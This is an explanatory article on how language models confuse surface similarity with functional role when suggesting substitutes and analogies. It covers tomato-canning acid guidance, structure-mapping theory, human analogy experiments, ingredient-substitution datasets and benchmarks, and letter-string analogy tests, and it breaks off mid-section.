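# Surface similarity and functional role in language models' advice on substitutes and analogies

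## Surface likeness, structure and functional role

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what they can use in place of something they lack: an ingredient, a tool, a cleaning product. Models also advise by analogy, comparing a user's situation to another and applying a lesson from it. Both kinds of advice rely on similarity. A shared name, appearance, category or usual setting is a *surface feature* if it could change without affecting whether the goal is reached. A thing's *functional role* is what it does in the causal process that produces the wanted result. Advice on substitutes goes wrong when it treats a shared surface feature as a shared role, and a few of these mistakes are dangerous. Psychologists studied the same confusion in people long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

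### Acid in canned tomatoes

Tomatoes are an example from home canning, because they sit close to the line between high-acid and low-acid foods. That line is a pH of 4.6 (a lower pH means more acid), and UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, puts tomatoes' natural pH between 4.5 and 4.8. *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium whose toxin causes botulism, does not grow at or below 4.6, so the US Department of Agriculture recommends adding acid to every jar. University of Minnesota Extension's *Canning at home*, reviewed in 2026, gives the dose for a quart as two tablespoons of bottled lemon juice, half a teaspoon of citric acid, or four tablespoons of vinegar at 5% acidity. A pint takes half as much. *Sorting Out Tomato Canning Directions* gives the same doses and says that a cook may add sugar to soften the taste but may not reduce the acid.

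Citric acid powder looks nothing like lemon juice, but it can replace the juice for acidifying food in canning. Fresh lemon juice looks almost exactly like bottled juice and comes from the same fruit, but the Minnesota guidance rules it out because its acidity varies and the rind may contaminate it. Lemons differ in acidity even within one variety, depending on how ripe they are and how they grew, according to Karen Blakeslee, a food scientist at Kansas State University (Rohr, 2023, *Lemon juice and vinegar for canning*). Bottlers have to meet a standard. For juice from concentrate, the federal rule quoted by the advice service Ask Extension requires at least 4.5% acid by weight.

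The role of the bottled juice is to deliver a known dose of acid. Bottled lime juice and store-bought frozen lemon juice can also do this. A squeeze of fresh lemon would probably acidify many jars enough, but the cook cannot tell which ones.

A replacement must do the job and also meet *safety conditions*, which are requirements for using it safely. Citric acid, for example, has to be food grade. Bottled lemon juice contains sulfites, so University of Minnesota Extension suggests citric acid, vinegar or frozen lemon juice for people allergic to sulfites.

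### What makes a replacement sound

A replacement is sound if using it in this setting leaves the chance of the wanted result about the same and adds no new harm. Written as a comparison of two interventions, with *o* for the original, *r* for the replacement, *c* for the setting, *G* for the goal and *H* for any harm that matters, the definition has two lines:

P(G | do(r), c) ≈ P(G | do(o), c)

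P(H | do(r), c) ≲ P(H | do(o), c)

The "do" comes from causal inference. It means somebody puts *r* in the jar and changes nothing else, which differs from observing how often *r* and success occur together. Plenty of cooks must have canned tomatoes with fresh lemon, or with no added acid at all, and stayed healthy, because many tomatoes are acidic enough on their own. Their good record is therefore weak evidence about what the lemon did.

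Three details of the definition matter later. First, the setting includes the amount. Vinegar is a sound replacement for bottled lemon juice at twice the volume, so advice that names the vinegar without the amount is incomplete. Second, how close "about the same" has to be depends on the stakes. A cook can accept a slightly thin sauce, but perhaps not a small added risk of botulism. Third, the definition is comparative, so a replacement can meet it and be as dangerous as the original.

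Whether a feature counts as surface depends on the goal. Iowa State Extension's *The Case for Bottled Lemon Juice in Canning* (2021) firmly recommends bottled juice for canning but adds that fresh lemons make excellent lemonade. Flavour matters most in lemonade, so citric acid powder, an excellent substitute in canning, becomes a poor one, and the legal minimum for acid no longer matters. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, likewise call a feature structural if it is causally relevant to reaching the goal and surface if it is not.

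### Structure mapping

The best-known theory of what makes an analogy good comes from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which set out to replace the idea that two things are alike in proportion to the number of features they share. Gentner observes that a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that doesn't make the analogy stronger.

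Gentner's theory describes each situation as a set of objects and statements about them. An *attribute* is a statement about one object, such as LARGE(x). A *relation* connects two or more objects or statements. First-order relations, such as COLLIDE(x, y), connect objects, while higher-order relations, such as CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], connect statements. An analogy maps the objects of a familiar situation, the base, onto the objects of a new one, the target. People who interpret it drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and prefer relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations, a preference Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*. The mapping must be one-to-one, so that no object in either situation has two partners.

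Her main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. These two relations have the same form, but people carry only the first over to the nucleus and the electron. Mass belongs to a system of connected relations that doesn't include heat. Attraction depends on mass and distance (F = Gm₁m₂/R²), and the lighter body revolves around the heavier one because the same force accelerates it more. If one of these facts changed, the others would have to change too.

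Sorting the shared statements also separates kinds of likeness that everyday speech runs together:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | A distant star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

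Gentner treats the difference between literal similarity and analogy as a matter of degree. Researchers often call analogies *near* when the two cases share surface features as well as relations, and *far* when they share only relations. Bottled lime juice is a near match for bottled lemon juice, and citric acid is a farther one. Fresh lemon juice is hard to place because it shares nearly every attribute and most of the relations but lacks a fixed acidity, the one property the jar depends on. Counting either shared attributes or shared relations would still rank it near the top.

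### The structure-mapping engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. Their small example compares water running from a beaker through a pipe into a vial with heat running from hot coffee along a bar into an ice cube. The programmers write out both situations by hand. In slightly simplified notation the water side contains:

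- CAUSE[GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)]
- GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))
- LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water)

The heat side has no statement about causes:

- GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
- FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
- LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee)

The engine starts by pairing individual statements. A relation can pair only with a relation of the same name, such as GREATER with GREATER or FLOW with FLOW, but different quantities can pair, so PRESSURE and DIAMETER can each pair with TEMPERATURE. Pairing two statements also pairs the things they are about. This produces fourteen candidate pairs, some of which conflict. Water pairs with heat because both flow, and also with coffee because both are liquids with a flat top.

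Next the engine merges the pairs into the largest sets that contain no contradiction. A set cannot match water with both heat and coffee, and it can include a pair of relations only if it also pairs their arguments. This produces three interpretations. One matches pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat, another matches diameter with temperature, and the third matches only water with coffee.

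The engine then searches for statements on the water side that connect to the matched ones but have no counterpart on the heat side. Only the pressure interpretation yields any, and its CAUSE statement carries over as a new claim that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

Finally it scores the interpretations. Each pair gets some evidence, and a matched relation passes 80% of its own evidence down to the pairs beneath it, so that pairs inside a deep structure end up with more. Pressure and temperature come first, diameter and temperature second, water and coffee last. (For this demonstration the programmers used the rules for literal similarity, so that attribute matches would show up at all. Under the rules for analogy, a lone attribute such as LIQUID gets no partner.)

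Matching water with coffee is a small example of the surface error, and the engine correctly ranks that match low. But the engine has two limits that matter for advice. First, the new claim is only a guess, and Falkenhainer and colleagues leave it to other programs to check whether it is true and useful for the purpose at hand. Second, the engine uses only the descriptions it is given. If the description of lemon juice omits that the acidity of fresh juice varies, fresh and bottled juice will match perfectly.

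Researchers disagree about whether form alone can separate structure from surface. Holyoak and Koh define the distinction by causes and explicitly reject a definition by the grammar of the statements. Acidity illustrates the problem with a grammatical definition, because "acidic" is an attribute, a statement about one thing, and a rule that discards attributes would discard the property that keeps the jar safe. The engine partly avoids this problem by keeping an attribute that forms part of a higher-order structure, and a good description of canning would put acidity under a CAUSE. The 1989 paper similarly concedes that diameter would enter the mapping in the water example if the question were about differing capacities for heat. In practice, the two definitions agree when the descriptions contain the right causal facts. The causal definition is the safer guide for judging advice, since a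 user who asks for a substitute has a goal, and somebody has to check the facts against it.

### What people remember and what they judge sound

The engine is given both cases, but a person with a problem first has to think of the second one. Psychologists therefore distinguish *retrieval*, bringing a similar case to mind, from *mapping*, working out which parts of the two cases correspond, and people are much worse at retrieval.

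In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to send many weak rays from different directions at once, so that they add up only at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will go off under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads.

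In one experiment with 143 students, the experimenters told those who had read a story to try to use it. Of those who had read the fortress story, 76% proposed converging rays, fully or in part, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. Among students whose story applied the same manoeuvre to a less similar problem, the figure was 49%. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story between two irrelevant ones. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 found the full solution, but without the hint the rate fell sharply. Holyoak and Koh summarise this work by saying that about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both. Most people had the answer in memory but did not connect it to the puzzle. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe the same pattern in several studies from the 1970s and 1980s, in which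 such transfer was much rarer when the two cases came from different fields and looked different.

Mapping can also fail. In a further experiment by Gick and Holyoak, students first invented their own plans for the general, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 students. This doesn't solve the original problem, because weak doses in succession harm tumour and tissue alike. The result is a fair illustration of how a neat parallel produces bad advice, although the students were told to write down any idea, including ones they would later reject, so some may not have believed in it.

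Holyoak and Koh separated the two kinds of likeness in one design. Their students read a story about a broken lightbulb, whose filament a laboratory repairs by aiming several weak beams at it from different sides, and then tackled the tumour puzzle. The story came in four versions. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using several beams was either that a strong one would break the glass, which parallels the healthy tissue, or that no single machine was strong enough, which does not. These are the shares of students who found the converging solution:

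| Version of the story | Before any hint | Before or after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, the type of beam mattered about as much as the reason for using several. After the hint, the type of beam made little difference (68% for laser against 64% for ultrasound), but the reason still mattered (78% against 54%). Holyoak and Koh call the result preliminary because each group had only 15 or 16 students and they tested a single surface change. They expect that several surface changes at once could also disturb mapping.

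Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, ran the larger test, and it is the one that researchers on language models have since borrowed from. Students read 32 short stories. About a week later they read new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. In one original, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter miss her because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises to leave hawks alone. An analogous new story keeps the plot and changes the cast: a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its attacker the computers it wanted and wins a promise of peace. A surface match keeps the cast and breaks the plot. An eagle gives a sportsman her feathers first, to buy his goodwill, and he shoots her with a bolt that carries them. In the second experiment there were four types of new story, all of which shared individual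 events with the original. Thirty-six students did the memory task, and a separate group rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well one could draw conclusions from one story to the other:

| New story shares with the original | Originals recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Cast and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Cast only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

People tended to recall stories with similar characters, but they judged a match to be sound when the plots were similar. Across the pairs of stories, the correlation between being memorable and being sound was practically zero (r = 0.008). Because similar characters might also have suggested a similar plot, Gentner and colleagues tested new stories that shared the type of characters with the original but almost none of the events. These still brought back 17% of the originals, compared with 7% for the analogies. Another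 experiment ruled out simple forgetting, because people could identify the structurally matching story in a recognition test with fixed choices.

The evidence on judgement is more mixed than the table suggests. Gentner and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Reed in which people sometimes rated mathematics problems that merely looked alike as more useful for solving each other than problems with the same structure. The raters may have lacked the mathematics to recognise a good match. If so, people may make similar mistakes when judging advice in a field they do not know, which is when most people ask for advice.

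Other psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike remembering one's own experience. Gentner reviews this argument in *Analogy* (2025). People asked to make a persuasive case produce many more analogies than people in memory tests, though they may invent some rather than remember them. To avoid this problem, Trench and Minervino (2015) used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% recalled and used the film, compared with 30% when it shared only the structure. The gap shrinks with expertise because specialists get better at recalling cases by structure. Relying on surface similarity is also often reasonable, since things that look alike often work alike. For example, a cook who uses lime juice because it resembles lemon juice is right, as long as both are bottled.

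Duncker described the opposite error. He asked people to mount candles on a door and gave them items including tacks and some small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People who received the boxes full of tacks, matches or candles found it less often than people who received them empty. Duncker called this *functional fixedness*, in which an object's usual use keeps people from noticing another use that its shape allows (called an affordance in experiments on tools). An adviser with this weakness doesn't recommend anything dangerous, but fails to notice that the box, or the jar of citric acid, would work.

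### Language models

A language model is a large neural network. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. The developers then train it on sample answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. To answer a question, the model produces one token at a time, each depending on everything before it.

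*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The answer then depends partly on the written steps, so a model that has just written what the acid in the jar is for may be less likely to suggest fresh lemon. Many recent models do this without being asked because their developers have trained them to.

The distinction between retrieval and mapping applies only loosely to language models, since they have no separate store of remembered stories that an experimenter could watch them search. It still helps in interpreting the experiments. "What can I use instead of bottled lemon juice?" requires the model to come up with a candidate, while a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates and tests only the comparison. People are far better at comparing candidates than at coming up with them, so a model that passes the multiple-choice version may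 have skipped the step where people mostly fail. Nobody writes out the causes for a language model, as the programmers did for the water and the coffee, so it has to learn what lemon juice does in a jar largely from how people write about lemon juice.

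## What text statistics and recipe data teach about replacements

The simplest way to learn about lemon juice from text is to count the words that appear near it. *Distributional similarity* measures how alike two words are by the contexts they share, on the old assumption in linguistics that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Here are some invented counts for a small collection of recipes:

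| | squeezed | fresh | add | powder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon juice | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| orange juice | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| citric acid | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers usually compare two rows by taking the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. For counts, the result is 1 if the two words have the same contexts in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

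cos(lemon juice, orange juice) = (6×5 + 8×9 + 5×4 + 0×0) / (√125 × √122) ≈ 0.99

cos(lemon juice, citric acid) = (6×0 + 8×0 + 5×6 + 0×3) / (√125 × √45) = 0.40

Orange juice and lemon juice are very similar by this measure, which shows which words can replace each other in a sentence, because both fit "add some fresh, squeezed ___". But orange juice has only a fraction of lemon juice's acid, so citric acid is a better substitute for lemon juice when canning tomatoes. Things that share sentences often share uses, so the measure gives a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't account for what either thing does.

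### Topical and grammatical neighbours

The result also depends on what counts as a context. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, showed this with word2vec, a program that learns word vectors (also called embeddings) instead of counting. Every word *w* and every context *c* gets a vector, here of 300 numbers, and the program estimates the probability that the pair came from real text as

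p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_w · v_c))

where v_w · v_c is the same sum of products as in the cosine. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for randomly generated pairs, of which there were fifteen for each real one. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors.

Levy and Goldberg trained the program on English Wikipedia with three kinds of context: the five words on either side, the two words on either side, or the words with a grammatical link to the target. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a two-word window around "discovers" catches "Australian", which is irrelevant to discovering, and misses "telescope". The grammatical version does the reverse, and it also labels the telescope as the thing somebody discovers *with*. The nearest neighbours came out very differently:

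| Word | Five-word window | Grammatical links |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | dumbledore, malfoy, snape | sunnydale, collinwood, greendale |
| Florida | gainesville, jacksonville, tampa | texas, louisiana, georgia |

Word vectors trained on windows of nearby words place a word close to others on the same topic, while vectors trained on grammatical links place it close to words of the same type. The nearest words to "Hogwarts" are characters at the school in the first case and other schools in the second. On two standard sets of word pairs, the grammatical vectors were best at ranking similar pairs above merely related ones, and the vectors from the widest window were worst.

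Levy and Goldberg call the second kind of likeness "functional", but they mean that the words behave alike in sentences. This helps an adviser somewhat, because it favours another juice over a lemon squeezer, but it doesn't separate a juice with enough acid from one without. They also found that the grammatical contexts that mattered most for their example words were mostly links such as "Batman *and* Superman" or "students *at* Hogwarts". Subjects and objects of verbs, which often show what a thing does, were missing from the top of the list, and Levy and Goldberg left the reason open.

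Word2vec is also outdated because it gives each word one vector whatever the context, whereas a modern language model computes a new one from the surrounding text. The modern model can therefore represent lemon juice differently in a question about canning than in one about lemonade, which is necessary if an ingredient's functional role depends on the goal.

### The case for learning roles from text

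Text also describes what things do. Canning guides explain why the jar needs acid, and chemistry books explain what acid is. A model predicting the next word after "She had no bottled lemon juice, so she acidified each quart with half a teaspoon of" will do better if its weights encode that citric acid acidifies food and that half a teaspoon is the right dose. "Orange" would be a bad prediction here, however similar orange and lemon juice are in other contexts. The training objective rewards knowledge of functional roles wherever that knowledge improves prediction, but most sentences about lemon juice can probably be completed without it. How well a model learns a role may therefore depend on how often people write about it.

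Word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" provide some evidence that text statistics carry relations as well as general likeness. In an old theory, words are points in a space, and the answer lies near B − A + C, the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 such problems to six language models and compared the answers with people's. The problems covered relations that matter for advice, including user and tool (farmer and tractor) and cause and effect (joke and laughter). Human raters then scored a selection of the answers from 1 to 7 on how well they preserved the relation.

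Five of the six models scored higher than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. This advantage came from a long tail of poor human answers and disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. Better answers tended to lie closer to the fourth corner of the parallelogram in a space of word vectors learned from web text, and closeness to C was not enough to explain the ratings.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the parallelogram has a weakness. The point B − A + C often lies nearest to one of the three words in the question, and programs get the famous answers, such as "queen" for king − man + woman, only because they exclude those words. The vectors also come from outside the six models, so the experiment cannot show how the models found their answers. One-word answers also leave out how much of a substitute to use. Still, the results are evidence against the view that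 learning from text can produce only surface similarity.

### Systems that suggest ingredients

Recipes allow a more direct test, because cooks often swap ingredients and write about it. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (Kim, Venkataramanan and Sheth, 2025) reviews 28 papers from 2009 to 2024 on programs that suggest replacements. Most of the programs learn an embedding, or vector, for each ingredient from recipes and suggest its nearest neighbours, assuming that foods people use in similar contexts can replace each other. Some rely on which ingredients appear together, which is riskier. Kim and colleagues point out that salt and pepper constantly appear together but cannot replace each other.

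Other programs use a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between named things. In FoodKG, for example, unsalted butter links to its nutrients and to the class of cow's milk butter, which belongs to the class of foods based on cow's milk. A 2020 system by Shirai and colleagues ranks candidates partly by word similarity, then removes any whose links lead to a class the user must avoid. In the same way, a graph can keep a beef patty from replacing a vegetarian one, even though their vectors are similar.

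A filter like this explicitly checks a safety condition, which similarity scores do not, and a user can trace why it removed a food. But it can only catch problems recorded in the graph. It also leaves the ranking of the remaining foods to other measures, so it may remove every dairy product from a list of butter substitutes without establishing which of the rest will hold a pastry together.

Researchers have taken training pairs from substitution guides, including some from university extension services, and from reviews containing phrases such as "substitute a for b". Fatemi, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Substitute Ingredients in Recipes*, built the most useful public dataset for comparing methods, Recipe1MSubs. They searched readers' comments on the recipes in Recipe1M, a collection of about a million online recipes, for "instead", "substitute", "in place of" and "replace".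 They kept a phrase if it named exactly two ingredients close to the keyword and only one of them was in the recipe. This produced 49,044 swaps for training, 10,729 for validation and 10,747 for testing.

Each record contains the two ingredients and the recipe's ID. One record replaces lemon with orange in a recipe that also contains watermelon and a sugar substitute. The swap seems fine there but would be a bad one in canned tomatoes. The dataset has no examples of bad swaps. Fatemi and colleagues used random ingredients as the wrong answers when training their program, GISMo.

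GISMo is a neural network that works on a graph of 6,653 ingredients and 1,645 flavour molecules. It combines the missing ingredient's vector with the average vector of the recipe's ingredients and scores every possible replacement. In *Large Language Models for Ingredient Substitution in Food Recipes*, Senath, Athukorala and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on examples of the task. They gave the models the name of the dish and the missing ingredient and asked for a single substitute.

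### How good the scores are

The standard score is the hit rate at one, the share of requests for which the program's first suggestion matches a swap that cooks recorded for that recipe:

Hit@1 = (1/N) × Σ 1[first suggestion is a recorded swap]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of requests. A program that matches 2,369 of the 10,747 test swaps gets about 22%. In the results below, Senath and colleagues measured the two Mistral scores and Fatemi and colleagues measured the others:

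| Method | Hit rate at one |
|---|---|
| Food2Vec: nearest word vector, learned from cooking instructions | 4.79% |
| R-FoodBERT: small language model trained further on readers' comments | 7.13% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, without fine-tuning | 14.20% |
| Lookup table: most frequent recorded swap for that ingredient | 18.10% |
| GISMo | 20.56% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 22.04% |

The last figure, from December 2024, appears to be the highest on the original dataset. Mistral 7B is small and now old, so a current model might well do better.

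Word vectors do badly at predicting which substitutes cooks use. A table that repeats what other cooks did is almost four times as accurate as Food2Vec. Much of the better programs' success also comes from repetition. Fatemi and colleagues divided the test swaps into those that had occurred in training with another recipe and those that had not. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the recorded answer in the program's list. On a scale of 0 to 100, GISMo scored 46.5 on the familiar swaps and 5.8 on the new ones, while the lookup table fell from 43.0 to practically zero.

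Cosine similarity is also limited for this task because it gives the same score in both directions, while swaps often work in only one. A cook may replace the sugar in a cake with applesauce, but is unlikely to replace applesauce with sugar. When Fatemi and colleagues randomly reversed half of the training pairs, GISMo's mean reciprocal rank fell slightly, from 31.3 to 30.6.

A hit rate of 22% may understate how many suggestions are good, because most ingredients have several decent substitutes and the comments may mention only one. GISMo's list of ten suggestions includes a recorded swap 54% of the time. The recorded answer also isn't always the obvious one. In a training example from Senath and colleagues, the preferred substitute for watermelon in a creamy watermelon pie is lime, and the rejected one is strawberry, which many cooks would probably have chosen.

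In the same paper, Mistral 7B Instruct had a hit rate of 10.7% on a sample of 1,000 requests when the prompt included the dish's title, and 6.8% when it also included the cooking instructions. This counts somewhat against the idea that these programs reason about roles, because instructions reveal a lot about what an ingredient is for and so should help. Senath and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt distracted the model. That is plausible for a model of this size, and it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether better models use such information.

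### Missing roles and allergens

Recipe1MSubs doesn't label what an ingredient does, such as binding, raising or acidifying. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate why this matters with applesauce, which can replace oil in a cake but not for frying chicken. Kim and colleagues use the example of eggs, which bind a cake, are the main ingredient in scrambled eggs, and glaze a croissant, where milk can replace them. A program can infer some of these roles from the rest of the recipe, but the score counts a miss that would still bind the cake the same as one that would ruin it.

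Some older work comes closer to capturing the roles ingredients play. A 2014 system for Thai cooking used handwritten rules about taste, flavour and texture, and a 2009 method grouped ingredients by what cooks do to them. But even cooking actions are an imperfect guide to an ingredient's role. Banana can replace egg in a cake, as Fatemi and colleagues note, even though cooks mash bananas and whisk eggs.

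The hit rate doesn't penalise allergens either. Almond flour counts as a hit if a cook recorded it as a substitute, even when the user is allergic to nuts, and a safe alternative that nobody recorded counts as a miss. Cooks tend to replace allergens with safer foods, so the data may favour safe substitutes, but the records don't include what a particular user must avoid. Kim and colleagues list GISMo among the allergy-safe systems, apparently because its paper gives allergies as a reason for swapping ingredients, but its evaluation contains no allergy test.

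Changes to the scoring can also hide a risk. Senath and colleagues refused to use one competing system as a baseline because most of its gains seemed to come from merging ingredients of the same category, so that basmati and barley counted as interchangeable. Barley, unlike rice, contains gluten, so a suggestion counted as correct under such scoring could make a person with coeliac disease seriously ill.

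The 2025 survey found large gaps in health and safety more broadly. Many swaps come from website users, and no experts have validated them. Several papers propose systems for people with health conditions without referring to medical guidelines, and "healthier" often has no clear definition. For instance, carbohydrate content alone does not determine whether a food suits someone with diabetes. Few systems use labels such as gluten-free, and the embedding methods rarely explain their suggestions. Kim and colleagues recommend combining embeddings with knowledge graphs and explicit rules, and having specialists test the result.

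*UMAMI* (Thapaliya, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a test in which a replacement has to satisfy every condition. The model gets a photo of a food, nutrient records and eight candidates from the same food family. A valid replacement must cut the target nutrient by at least 20%, raise no other restricted nutrient by more than 25%, and stay within the person's limits. If no candidate qualifies, the right answer is "none".

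Small models' results varied widely on this test. Even with the original food correctly identified and with written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. Of the 1,032 replacements it chose, 909 met the main goal, but only 419 kept the other nutrients within bounds. Bad advice commonly has this flaw, where the replacement does the job but fails a safety condition. The model also answered "none" in just 86 of the 440 cases that called for it. Qwen3-8B, with a separate program identifying the food, was right in 18% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 93% with it on. Thapaliya and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the permitted answer length. The test covers only nutrients, so a valid answer could still contain an allergen or not work in the dish.

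*FlavourBench* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) tested 27 current frontier models on 534 tasks, each of which asks for three ingredients out of eight. In the substitution tasks, 80% of the raw score is similarity to the original ingredient in a set of ingredient vectors, and the rest is how well the three choices go together. Grok 4.6 came first with 65.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 65.0, a difference too small to be meaningful. In a separate group of tasks with dietary limits, such as vegetarian food, any selection that breaks a limit scores zero.

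One prompt asks for alternatives to Boursin, a soft cheese, that preserve "its dairy role". The lowest-ranked model gave fromage blanc, quail egg and goose egg, and got 15 points. That is a bad answer, but it lost points for distance between vectors, and the scoring doesn't test whether eggs can do what the cheese does. Chen and Hayretci did check three related sets of vectors against Recipe1MSubs, where the recorded swap ranked above roughly 80% of the ingredients in its food group. They also state that the benchmark doesn't test safety advice or cooking outcomes. When they trained a small model on the highest-scoring answers, its score on new tasks rose by 13 points more than the score of a control model trained only on the answer format. A developer who used such a score as a training target would teach the model to follow similarity in the vectors.

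*Epicure* (Radzikowski and Chen, 2026), which describes ingredient vectors of this kind, proposes a search closer to functional roles. To replace parmesan in a vegan dish, a program would look for ingredients that match its umami, fattiness and hardness, rather than its overall profile. This is sensible, but the vectors track these properties loosely (correlations of 0.50, 0.22 and 0.23), and the three properties leave out other things a cheese does, such as melting.

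Recent papers also pay more attention to allergies. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a benchmark of food-safety advice, lists allergen handling among the principles that practical-sounding answers can violate. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes a user with a tree-nut allergy who wants to make macarons, which normally contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini, with the allergy in its context, warned the user and suggested nut-free sweets. An assistant using the xMemory memory system answered a direct question correctly but did not account for the allergy when the question was indirect. xMemory used text embeddings in this test, and the request for macarons may not have been similar enough to a note about tree nuts to retrieve it.

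## Experiments on letter, word and story analogies

A model that suggests replacing lemon juice with citric acid in canning may have inferred what the juice does, or it may have learned the substitution from a canning guide. Researchers cannot tell which from recipe data, but letter puzzles can help because experimenters can write new ones that appear on no website. These puzzles involve no chemistry or cooking, so they test only one part of good advice, the ability to apply a relation from one case to another.

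### One puzzle in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed *letter-string analogies* as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. Here is a typical one:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m. In the example, the last letter changed from d to e, the next letter of the alphabet, so l becomes m. The answer i j k e also fits the example, under the rule "change the last letter to e", but that rule copies a detail instead of the relation. Researchers count i j k m as correct because people largely agree on it.

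A language model could produce i j k m without having learned a general rule. Its training text is full of the ordinary alphabet, and some websites discuss puzzles like this one. Researchers therefore shuffle the alphabet and show the solver the new order, such as this one, written here in groups of five letters:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, discuss this problem:

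b f z t → b f z n

p d i c → ?

In the new order, the letters b, f, z and t are neighbours and n follows t, so the last letter has again been replaced by the next one. The second string ends in c, and the letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Somebody who slips back into the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d, and somebody who copies the changed letter would write p d i n. The rule and mere familiarity lead to different answers here, although they can lead to the same one in the ordinary alphabet.

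### The case for GPT-3

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) started the debate. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy, without training it on the tasks, and compared it with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Their letter strings used the ordinary alphabet. Some problems changed the last letter, as above, while others extended a sequence, sorted it, repaired a wrong letter or removed a repeated one. In harder versions, the second string ran backwards, doubled every letter or replaced letters with numbers. GPT-3 did better than the 57 students overall (its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs), and both did worse as more of these alterations were combined. GPT-3 could also transfer a rule from letters to words, such as changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot" when given that a b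 c becomes a b d.

To rule out memorised puzzles, Webb and colleagues invented a new task, the digit matrix:

[3] [5] [7]

[1] [3] [5]

[5] [7] [ ]

The digits go up by 2 along each row, so the missing digit is 9. Harder grids combine several rules. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of grid, although the best student got everything right. In a replication titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download.

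On word analogies, GPT-3 matched or beat people on three sets of problems and did slightly worse than them on a fourth. One set includes relations of use, such as "drive : car :: burn : ?" with the choices "wood" and "fire". The answer is "wood", because people drive cars and burn wood. "Fire" is at least as closely associated with burning, but it isn't the thing people burn. In the fourth set, both GPT-3 and people did worse when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning. Lewis and Mitchell left word analogies out of their own tests because they thought word vectors probably make these easy for language models.

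### Altered alphabets and moved blanks

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was repeating its training data. When they shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of problem. Lewis and Mitchell raised the same objection in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* and then ran a larger study.

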